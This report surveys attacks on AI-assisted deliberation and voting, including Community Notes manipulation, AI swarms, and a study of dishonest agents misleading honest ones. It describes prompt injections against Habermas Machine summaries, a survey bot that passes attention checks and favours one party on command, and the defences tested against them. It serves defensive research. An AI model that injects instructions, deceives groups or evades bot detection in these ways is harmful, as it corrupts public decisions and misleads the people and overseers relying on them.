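The rule uses four measures for each side of the political scale: strength of support, strength of opposition, number of raters, and number of those raters with views far from the centre. A new note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures. It must also reach a minimum level of support, and no rejected note may match or beat it on every measure. The note must still pass after the rule adds one imaginary opposing rating with the maximum weight.

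Laprevotte proves several properties that the rule has if the raters' inferred viewpoints and the list of earlier notes stay fixed:

- If one note qualifies, any note with evidence at least as strong on every measure also qualifies.
- A supporting rating can never disqualify a note.
- Adding a published note to the list can only make it easier for later notes to qualify, and adding a rejected note can only make it harder.
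- One extra opposing rating can't make a published note fail the basic test, which leaves out the imaginary rating.

X's core algorithm lacks the second property. A note's score is close to an average of its ratings, so a mildly supportive rating can pull it below the threshold. A note also needs a certain number of ratings to pass, because the algorithm penalizes intercepts. Laprevotte estimates that this penalty has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. Of the unpublished notes that passed the core algorithm's other tests, about a third would eventually reach the threshold if they received more ratings like those they already had.

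To test the proposal, Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, and 35,945 that X had not. It published the notes they had in common a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. Invited raters' ratings were Helpful 85.8% of the time for notes that only the rule published, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 90.8% for all notes that X published.

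Laprevotte also simulated attacks by established accounts. In these tests, a note could appear if either the core algorithm or the new rule approved it.

| Attack | System | 1 account | 5 accounts | 10 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress a published note | Core algorithm | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Suppress a published note | Core algorithm or precedent | 5.6% | 52.5% | 78.7% | 91.8% |
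| Promote an unpublished note | Core algorithm | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
| Promote an unpublished note | Core algorithm or precedent | 2.7% | 17.7% | 48.0% | 69.3% |

The percentages are the shares of notes that the accounts could change. With a second route to publication, an attacker must defeat both systems to suppress a note but only one to promote it. The second route protects strongly against suppression by a single account, but hardly at all against 20. Laprevotte tested a stricter version that also calculates the result with one supporting rating removed. It reduced the share of notes that five accounts could promote from 17.7% to 11.9%, but it published 45% fewer additional notes and lost most of the gain in speed.

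The simulations leave out most of X's other safeguards. The proofs also leave out the main step of synthetic consensus, in which accounts change their apparent viewpoints by rating other notes. If an attacker published several weak notes, those notes could become precedents for more.

### AI writers and AI raters

Human raters decide which notes appear, but an AI writer can adapt its notes to the algorithm. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict a note's factor and intercept from its text, with moderate accuracy. A writer could use such a model to compare drafts and submit the one most likely to appeal to both sides. This could help the writer avoid partisan language, or find the most acceptable wording for a misleading claim.

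Vague wording may not be enough to win broad support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) used language models to estimate how ambiguous the statements in two large public discussions were. More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The study concerned policy statements, so the result may not apply to fact-checking notes.

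AI raters could do more damage than AI writers, because raters make the final decision. Synthetic consensus requires each account to maintain a consistent viewpoint across many ratings, which is tedious for people but easy for software. Truong and colleagues suggest that using language models to help people write notes could also make the system more vulnerable to coordination. Neither study tested AI raters.

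Honest AI raters could also distort the algorithm's results, because it rewards agreement across viewpoints without checking whether the raters judged independently. Suppose many accounts use the same politically neutral model, and it mistakenly classifies a note as accurate. The accounts' factors are close to zero, so the algorithm can't attribute their support to a shared viewpoint. In the simplified calculation, 14 such ratings would lift a note above 0.40, whereas raters at +0.5 could never do so by themselves. Requiring support from both sides might not help, since small random differences would put some accounts slightly to the left and others slightly to the right.

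X could add more dimensions to the algorithm, which might help it detect such a bloc. But Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions may capture differences in writing style or humour instead of meaningful disagreements. The algorithm might then reward a note for appealing to people with different senses of humour.

### Open data and security

X publishes the Community Notes code and all the ratings, with a 48-hour delay. An attacker can use them to work out how the system models each account and to practise on a private copy. Selvam and colleagues estimate that preparing the text of every note for their prediction model cost no more than $20. The delay hides the latest ratings, but a longer one would probably add little protection, because attackers can learn most of what they need from old notes.

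All three studies of Community Notes depended on the same data, and the first led to a new defence. Meta uses the same core algorithm, and Truong and colleagues report that TikTok does too. Neither company gave researchers access to its data or code, so they tested X's system instead. Secrecy may make an attack on those platforms harder to plan, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how many ratings an attack would need or whether the defences work.

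## Attacks on discussion and on AI-written summaries

Participants in a discussion can write anything, unlike Community Notes raters, who can choose from only three ratings. An attacker can therefore try to change other people's minds, drive them away or mislead the language model that summarises the discussion.

### AI swarms

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied tones, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

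Parts of this threat already exist. Language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data. None of these is a documented swarm with all five properties.

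Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions about the harms of swarms "conditional claims". They expect agents in many communities to make an opinion look widely shared, and people to adopt it because their peers seem to hold it. They also expect coordinated harassment to drive people out of public debate. In a vote, this would increase the influence of the accounts that stayed. If 20 false accounts joined 100 residents and half the residents left, the false accounts would go from 17% to 29% of participants.

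One proposed way to detect swarms of AI agents is to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. But genuine grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and an attacker could train its agents to imitate such campaigns.

### False participants among AI agents

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a few dishonest AI agents can mislead the rest of a group. Ten agents discussed a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them argued for a single false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer, and another model classified what the agent had said publicly.

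Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions.

A moderator who read the transcript would underestimate how many agents the attackers had misled. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer in private contradicted the false claim only 61.9% of the time.

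To check whether the agents were just reporting what the group seemed to think, the researchers asked again for each agent's own view. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

Adding honest agents did little to limit the harm from a single attacker, which misled 45.6% of agents in one-to-one conversations and 39.3% in groups of ten, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Honest agents also spread the error. With three attackers, an agent's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round was 9% if no other honest agent had adopted it and 66% if at least five had. In five of the six models, half the final damage had occurred by the end of the first round.

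Choosing a more accurate model may not solve the problem. On one set of questions, two models each answered 85% correctly before being attacked. Under attack, one changed 25% of its correct answers and the other changed 80%.

People may be harder to sway than AI agents. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. This suggests that Huang and colleagues' figures are a better guide to discussions among AI agents than to discussions among people.

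### Groups of people and AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed each one their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The table shows how similar the whole group's descriptions were at the end.

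| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | 0.594 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents slightly increased agreement, although that condition had only three. Larger minorities of agents disrupted it. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, agreement recovered, but the group mostly settled on the agents' kind of description. People tended to describe the shape as a sitting rabbit, while agents listed triangles and squares.

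Agents influenced the wording well before they formed a majority. When they made up 33.3% of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in its final shared vocabulary, because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Copies of one model can therefore act like a voting bloc even if nobody coordinates them.

None of these agents was trying to manipulate the group. In another test at 33.3%, the researchers told agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by another 9.6%, and the agents' influence on the group's ideas more than doubled relative to their influence on its wording. An operator could use stubborn agents to prevent agreement or shape it. Political debates might go differently, because people care more about policy than about the names of shapes.

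### AI personas in a real debate

*Believed but Not Said* had no human participants, and Chen and colleagues' participants knew that some of their partners might be AI.

The human participants at first resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but they gradually adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm. In a real debate, people may not suspect that they are talking to AI.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses how undisclosed AI accounts used identity and rhetoric to gain authority in messages they posted to an online forum during a field experiment. The accounts used invented identities, and the experiment profiled users' demographics without their consent. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. The messages can show which tactics the accounts used, but not how many people they persuaded.

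### How the Habermas Machine works

A false participant may not need to persuade anyone if a language model writes the group's conclusion. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people:

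1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
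6. Participants write critiques of the winner. The system uses them to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In three sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. Participants also said they had moved closer to the group's view in 30% of rounds, so a manipulated statement might influence them as well as the officials who read it.

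A false participant can act at three points. A false opinion affects both the statements the first model drafts and the vote the second model predicts.

The second point of attack is the participants' own rankings. If a group of five prefers one draft to another by three to two, two extra accounts can reverse the result.

An attacker who poses as a dissenter may gain the most influence by writing critiques. In Tessler and colleagues' groups, minorities averaged 29% of the members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in those revised after critiques. As in Polis, a fake minority would get the same protection as a real one.

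*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the system assumes participants are sincere, and calls for tests with people who try to manipulate it.

### Prompt injection in consensus statements

In a prompt injection, a participant submits text that a language model may follow as an instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this attack using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The tests covered 62 policy questions and seven small or inexpensive models, including versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. Each model wrote a consensus statement from three to six opinions, then another after an attack text had replaced one of the opinions.

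Some attacks told the model to ignore its task, while others imitated a finished answer and then added a new task. Some supported the policy and others criticised it. The attacks used five kinds of rhetoric: emotional appeals, false authorities, misleading statistics, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible.

| Attack | Original statement | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
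|---|---|---|
| For the policy | Ambiguous | 79.2% |
| For the policy | Against | 58% |
| Against the policy | Ambiguous | 49.2% |
| Against the policy | For | 35.3% |

The most effective attacks were direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible. This suggests that the models failed mainly because they mistook a participant's text for the organiser's instructions, and less because they were open to persuasion. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties also worked better than attacks favouring those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

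Some of these statements might have changed even without an injection, because each attack also removed a genuine opinion. In a group split three to two, losing one member of the majority leaves a tie. The tests also left out the Habermas Machine's elections, in which the other participants could have rejected a manipulated draft.

### Distortions without instructions

Like the false news articles aimed at AI forecasters, text without instructions can distort a summary and still pass a filter for prompt injection.

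An operator can submit the same view many times in different words. If it adds 50 paraphrases to 100 genuine comments, they make up a third of the total. The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it doesn't stop an operator from adding votes through near-identical participants. Goldberg and colleagues report that organisers of large conversations sometimes have to remove statements that are too similar, which takes a lot of human work. Removing them can also hide real agreement, for example when 30 residents independently complain about the same junction.

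An attacker can also claim false expertise. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so an attacker posing as a traffic engineer could get a false accident figure into the group's statement. In Gudiño-Rosero's tests, attacks that cited false authorities worked less well than direct orders. But those attacks were prompt injections, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat an ordinary opinion backed by a false credential.

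The third method is to exaggerate. Suppose five residents discuss how many days a week to close Main Street to cars. Four want two days and the fifth wants four. A statement that follows the average will propose 2.4 days, but the fifth resident can raise this to three by asking for seven. If the revised statement overweights the minority as much as the statements in Tessler and colleagues' study did, the figure rises to about 3.2. A statement that followed the median would propose two days whether or not the fifth resident exaggerated.

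The vote limits this tactic because the other four can rank such a draft last. Using rankings also helps. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that adding up the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them.

### What generative social choice guarantees

A single statement may leave some people out, however carefully a model writes it. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead produce a short list of statements and prove that the list represents sufficiently large groups.

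Suppose 100 residents will get a list of five statements. The method looks for the statement and group of 20 residents for which the least enthusiastic member's support is highest. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

Each resident ends up with one of the five statements, and each statement represents 20 people. The guarantee rules out a particular kind of complaint shared by 20 or more people. For example, there can't be 20 people who would all rate some missing statement at least 4 out of 5 while each rates their own statement below 4.

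The basic proof assumes that the language model can predict every person's ratings and find the best statement for any group. It also takes the participants' preferences as given, so its guarantee covers false participants as well as real ones. If an operator adds 25 accounts to the 100 residents, the false accounts make up a fifth of the 125 participants, which is enough to secure one of the five statements. The damage is roughly proportional to the number of false accounts, but readers would see a statement from an invented group listed alongside four from real groups.

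### Filtering, structuring and counting

Gudiño-Rosero tested three layers of defence on one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The first used another language model to detect and delete injections. The second replaced each opinion with a stance and a short list of reasons, which helps separate participants' text from instructions. The third trained the model to list every participant's stance and tally the stances before writing.

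| Defence | Statements whose stance changed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, but the error rate fell by only about ten percentage points, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's poor counting. A model given a calculator instead of the extra training had an error rate of 29.6%.

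The full defence also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Structured opinions can lose nuance, such as when a resident supports a closure only if buses still run. Attackers can study a published detector and may learn to write injections that it misses.

Counting people instead of sentences prevents one account from inflating support for a view by posting 50 paraphrases of it. One operator can still inflate support with 50 accounts that post once each, unless the platform can tell that the accounts belong to the same operator.

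### Tracing a summary to its contributors

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes linking each clause of a summary to the contributions behind it. The system would look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause, then remove a contribution and regenerate the summary to check whether the clause disappeared. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them. Zaghouani presents this as a design for others to test.

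Paraphrases could defeat the removal test. If ten accounts make the same false claim in different words, removing any one account's contribution may leave the clause unchanged, so each would seem to have had no influence. The system would have to remove similar contributions together.

The design also gives small groups extra protection. A participant can normally challenge three clauses per round, but a member of a group that makes up 5% of the discussion could challenge almost five. An operator with 20 accounts in such a group could file nearly 100 challenges in a round.

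### Several summaries

An organiser could ask several models for separate summaries and compare them. This would help most if the models made different mistakes. But in Gudiño-Rosero's tests, all seven models were more vulnerable when the original consensus was ambiguous, so they might well fail on the same questions.

The models should also work separately, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that one misled model could mislead the others if they discussed their drafts. Zaghouani cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several answers beat the best form of discussion between models by a factor of six.

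Another option is to divide the participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a hypothetical deliberation among 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from each group of ten tables, and then combine those ten results. Participants could check the text at each level, and an injection would directly affect only one table. The article calls for tests of this approach.

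How the organiser assigns seats would matter a great deal. If each level followed its majority, an operator who could choose seats would need 216 accounts to control the outcome, with six at each of six tables in six of the ten clusters. With random seating, the same 216 accounts would hold a majority at only about one of the 100 tables.

### Asking participants to approve the result

Zaghouani's design requires people to approve the final text and lets them veto it. The Habermas Machine experiments tested a form of approval by having participants vote on the statements, but didn't test it against organised false voters.

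Participants' approval is also weak evidence that a process was fair. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money between charities. They preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because these seemed more inclusive. But the facilitators did not make participation more equal or significantly improve agreement, and they measurably steered the outcome.

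The approval rule determines how many false accounts an attacker needs. If anyone can veto a statement, one false account can block it. If a statement needs 80% approval and all 100 residents support it, blocking it takes at least 26 false accounts. Passing a statement that only 70 of them support takes 50 false accounts.

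## Limiting how much influence one operator can buy

An attack that takes 50 false accounts is a more serious threat if those accounts are cheap. Language models can produce the text and answers that such accounts submit at almost no cost, so most of the remaining cost comes from opening the accounts and keeping them.

### The price of a fake participant

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, submitted years before language models could have written them. One college student had submitted about 7.7 million under invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on another 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each.

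Software can now produce individual answers for much less money. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys. It gives a language model an age, income, education, home state and party, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It can also imitate a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing mistakes. Running on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It declined 97.7% of the tasks that a model can do but few people can, such as reciting the US Constitution.

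Completing a survey cost about 5 cents and would typically pay $1.50, so an operator could profit while distorting the results. A two-sentence instruction to favour the Republicans raised their share of the model's answers on the 2028 presidential race from 38% to 97%. The same instruction required the model to report each invented respondent's own party accurately.

Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have put the other candidate ahead. The number is small because the race was close. A lead of one percentage point among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 false answers would reverse it.

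At 5 cents each, 52 answers cost $2.60, but the operator would also need 52 accounts that a survey company had accepted and invited to that poll. To save time, Westwood ran most of his tests by having the model generate answers without entering them on a live survey page. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where the company tracks each respondent's history and devices and looks for unusual patterns across accounts. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. He withheld the scripts that submit the answers but published the code that generates them.

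Field data suggest that few AI agents were taking surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study of responses from 13 companies. A detection tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from the other 12. The flagged accounts were probably old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because their answers were poor and chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

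The tool had caught all 125 test surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few tests, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%, more than the share it flagged at the 12 companies. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can check the tool. The study's count also excludes any agents that the tool missed.

### Why accounts can't prove they are separate

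In *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that named the attack, the computer scientist John Douceur showed how little a platform can learn about its accounts without outside help. If the platform gives each account a task that uses a scarce resource, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit, an operator with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as 1,000 users. If the platform tests accounts at different times, the operator can reuse the same computer and open any number of accounts.

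Asking existing users to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a new account needs only three existing users to vouch for it, an operator with three accounts can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

A test of human ability, such as recognising objects in a distorted picture, relies on human attention being scarce, so it stops working once software can pass it. Westwood's program entered answers on pages that displayed a badge for reCAPTCHA, a common test of this kind, although he didn't use any of the services that solve its puzzles.

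The alternative is to trust an authority that certifies each participant's identity. Platforms often do this without planning to. A site that allows one account per phone number, for example, relies on phone companies not to hand out numbers too freely. Douceur warned that an unrelated change at the authority can undermine such a check. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that he offered no way to ensure that the authority gives each person only one identity.

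### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

If a platform can't count people, it could choose a voting rule under which extra votes never help. Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that this leaves very little choice if the rule must also treat all options alike and never reward anyone for staying away. Every such rule has a fixed probability of ignoring the votes and picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one all voters prefer, or flips a coin if they disagree.

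Suppose two options have one vote each, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If a second vote for the first option raised its chance, its supporter would have a reason to open a second account. To prevent this, a voting rule must keep the chance at 50% with two votes to one, and by the same argument with three to one. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that even 100 votes to one would lead to a coin flip.

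Their remedy is to make extra votes cost something. Suppose each voter values winning at $1,000 and an extra account costs $30, or 0.03 of that value. As long as both sides have at least one vote, the best rule gives the leading option a winning chance of

0.5 + 0.03 × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

An extra account raises the chance of winning by at most three percentage points, which is worth $30, so opening one isn't profitable. A lead of 17 votes makes victory certain, so if 64 of the 100 residents in the traffic example wanted to close Main Street and 36 didn't, the closure would win. Leads smaller than 17 votes are rare in large groups, so there the rule almost always picks the option that most people prefer.

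This fails if supporters share the cost, since a $30 account split among 64 people costs each of them only 47 cents. Wagman and Conitzer also derived the best rule that resists such groups, but it would give the closure only a 51.7% chance. The result would also be close to a coin flip if a single voter, such as a developer, stood to gain $1 million from the vote, because the factor of 0.03 would have to fall to 0.00003.

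### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel about an issue. Each participant has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits, so ten votes use 100. Each additional vote uses more credits than the last, so people should cast many votes only on the issues that matter most to them.

An operator can avoid the rising price of votes by splitting credits across accounts. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, while 100 accounts with one credit each can buy 100 votes in total. In general, C credits divided equally among m accounts buy √(C × m) votes.

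Charging for accounts doesn't always stop an operator from saving money by splitting votes among several of them. Suppose a platform uses quadratic voting, so that casting n votes from one account takes n² credits, and charges $1 per credit and $30 per account. Casting 100 votes from one account would cost $10,030. Casting five votes from each of 20 accounts would cost $1,100, with $500 going to credits and $600 to accounts.

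If the platform instead gives every new account 100 free credits, an operator with 100 accounts can cast 1,000 votes, 100 times as many as with one account. The operator would have the same advantage in ordinary voting. The sybilproof betting pool avoids this problem because ten $1 bets count the same as one $10 bet, but quadratic voting can't work this way unless it stops charging more for each additional vote.

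### Rules that tolerate a share of false voters

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some voters will be false and propose voting rules that protect the status quo. Conitzer's result doesn't apply to these rules because they don't treat all options alike. The rules are meant to provide safety, meaning that false voters can't force a change that most genuine voters oppose, and liveness, meaning that genuine voters can still bring about a change that the false ones oppose.

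For a yes-or-no proposal, let σ be the share of voters who are false. The proposal passes only if it gets more than

1/2 + σ/2

of all votes. Suppose 25 false accounts join the 100 residents. They make up 20% of the voters, so the proposal needs more than 60% of 125 votes, which means at least 76. Even if all 25 false accounts vote yes, at least 51 residents must agree, and that is a majority. A lower threshold wouldn't guarantee this.

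The added safety also makes proposals easier to block. If all 25 false accounts vote no, a proposal needs votes from 76 of the 100 residents, so the closure, with 64 supporters, would fail.

| Share of false voters | Votes needed | Support needed among genuine voters if all false ones vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
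| 30% | More than 65% | More than 93% |
| 33.3% | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

Once a third of the voters are fake, they can veto any change. This helps an attacker who benefits from the status quo, such as a company that wants to stop a new regulation.

The organiser also has to know σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating it by inspecting a random sample of accounts, for instance through their Facebook profiles. Language models can fill a profile with years of plausible history, so inspectors would now probably underestimate σ. If the council assumed that 10% of accounts were false when the true share was 20%, the proposal would need 69 votes, and the 25 false accounts could pass it with the support of only 44 residents.

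Low turnout increases an operator's influence, because the operator can make all its accounts vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) mentions a public budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which about 4,800 of 64,000 eligible people (7.5%) took part. If an operator had added 2,400 accounts, they would have cast a third of the votes, enough for a veto, while making up less than 4% of the electoral roll.

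Meir and colleagues propose adding imaginary votes for the status quo. With 125 voters, 25 imaginary votes against a change have the same effect as the 60% threshold. Adding more imaginary votes can make up for people who don't vote, but it makes change even harder. The trade-off improves if the active voters are a random sample, or if non-voters pass their votes to an active voter with similar views.

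### Limiting what each account can change

A threshold for the whole vote is of little use on a platform where many of the thousands of posts or statements have hardly any ratings. If no honest user has rated an item, one false account determines both its mean and its median. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) therefore limit how far any single voter can move any score. If the limit is L, then F false voters can move a score by at most F × L.

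One of their building blocks is a modified median. It chooses the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each rating

The first term pulls the score towards a neutral value of 0. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however extreme it is. The table shows the results with L set to 0.1 and ratings from −1 to 1.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Modified median |
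|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false rating of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 false ratings of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 honest ratings of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 20 honest ratings of 0.3 and 5 false ratings of 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The drawback, shown in the third row, is that an item that deserves 0.8 needs eight honest ratings to reach it. Halving L would halve the effect of each false rating on a new item but double the number of honest ratings needed.

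The complete method, Mehestan, also corrects for raters who are habitually harsh or generous, which takes far more data. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers a unanimous opinion once enough people have rated each item. For four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, their formula requires 1,280 raters per item when L is 0.1, which is probably more than necessary. In simulations with only 150 voters, the same limit made the results more accurate under attack and only slightly less accurate without one.

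The bound still grows with every account. Ten false raters can push an unrated item to the top of the scale, and the method does not stop an operator from opening ten accounts. The influence limiter instead caps the total damage from all accounts, but it makes newcomers wait a long time to gain influence.

### What identity checks cost

Every check also burdens honest users. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, note that organisations which want as many participants as possible are reluctant to use checks that put people off. They recommend combining lighter checks with better voting rules.

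| Check | What an operator needs for 1,000 accounts | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 1,000 numbers, or about $3,000 a month at $3 each | Small for most people, but it shuts out those without their own number |
| Refundable $100 deposit | $100,000, which costs about $5,000 a year at 5% interest | They can't use the $100, and some can't afford it |
| Government identity | 1,000 stolen, forged or borrowed identities | They lose their anonymity, and some have no documents |
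| Personhood credential | 1,000 people willing to lend theirs | They must enrol, perhaps in person, and trust the issuer |

Requiring phone numbers suits a platform where little is at stake, but $3,000 a month is a minor expense for an operator who would gain $1 million.

A $100 deposit costs a careful operator only $5 a year in lost interest per account, unless the platform sometimes catches false accounts and keeps their deposits. If it catches one in ten each year, the expected annual cost rises to $15 per account. But the platform also takes $100 from each honest user it wrongly accuses, so a larger deposit makes each mistake more serious.

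A platform doesn't have to verify every account. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) studied schemes that check only whether certain groups of votes came from different people and discard some votes if they didn't. He worked out when this is enough to remove the incentive to vote twice, using majority voting as one example. Checking only the accounts that decided a close result would inconvenience far fewer people than checking every account at sign-up.

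Government ID checks are the most direct form of Douceur's trusted authority, but they can expose people who comment on sensitive subjects. Personhood credentials try to avoid this. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then certifies a secret key on that person's phone. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the key with the site's name to produce a code. That code is the same every time the person uses the site, so the site can refuse a second account. Other sites receive different codes, so sites can't track the person by comparing them.

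The protection depends on issuers enrolling only real people, and each person only once. If a platform accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can open five accounts. A careless or corrupt issuer can create credentials for any number of fake people, and the privacy of the system makes them hard to find.

### Real people who lend their accounts

A personhood credential shows that a real person enrolled, but not who is typing or who decided what to type. Its owner can log in and then let an AI agent use the account, and the platform will still register one person with one account. Westwood makes the same point about identity checks for surveys, which can confirm that a person started the survey but not that the same person finished it.

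*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker identities for Amazon Mechanical Turk. An operator who paid 1,000 people $20 each to lend their accounts would spend $20,000.

Repeated face scans would make lending a credential less convenient, but the owner could pass each scan and then let the software resume. The credential requirement still means an operator has to recruit one real person for every account, which is slower than buying phone numbers, and any of the 1,000 recruits might report the scheme.

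Banning AI help altogether would be hard to enforce and would affect many ordinary users. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific's panel in which 34% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Schroeder and colleagues point out that openly declared AI tools could help people take part if they lack time or don't write the language well.

Verified people can also coordinate. Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, simulated polls in which every voter had a verified identity. The software recommended a few arguments to each voter, based partly on links other voters had drawn between arguments. When coordinated voters flooded the system, each voter saw a much smaller share of the available reasons. Giving more weight to links that many people had drawn worked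 markedly better than weighting all links equally.

### Random invitation

A platform can also choose at random who takes part in each decision. In the Community Notes example, inviting 1% of accounts for each note meant an operator needed about 1,000 accounts, instead of ten, to expect ten invitations. To be 95% sure of getting ten, it would need about 1,570.

The number rises a hundredfold because each false account has only a one-in-100 chance of an invitation, and the operator can no longer choose where its accounts go. But the operator's overall share doesn't change, so if 20% of all accounts are false, about 20% of those invited will be too. If everyone would have voted anyway, invitations therefore make no difference on average, and small panels make the result depend more on chance. An operator with 40% of all accounts would lose a simple majority vote of the whole platform if everyone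 else opposed it, but would hold a majority on about a quarter of randomly chosen panels of 11.

A stronger version draws names from a list that the operator can't add to. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by random phone calls or from lists of postal addresses are probably immune to his attack. A council could write to 1,000 randomly chosen households and give each a code for the consultation. False accounts would be useless without a code, so the operator would have to find invited residents and persuade them to hand theirs over. The council would have to pay for postage, and many households wouldn't reply. Residents who had something to say but received no letter would have to let others speak for them.

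### Detecting coordination

Where anyone can join, the remaining option is to look for accounts that behave too much alike. On a blockchain, investigators often trace the money that funded each wallet, but operators can hide the connection by sending the money through an exchange. Detection programs trained on known cases may also miss new strategies.

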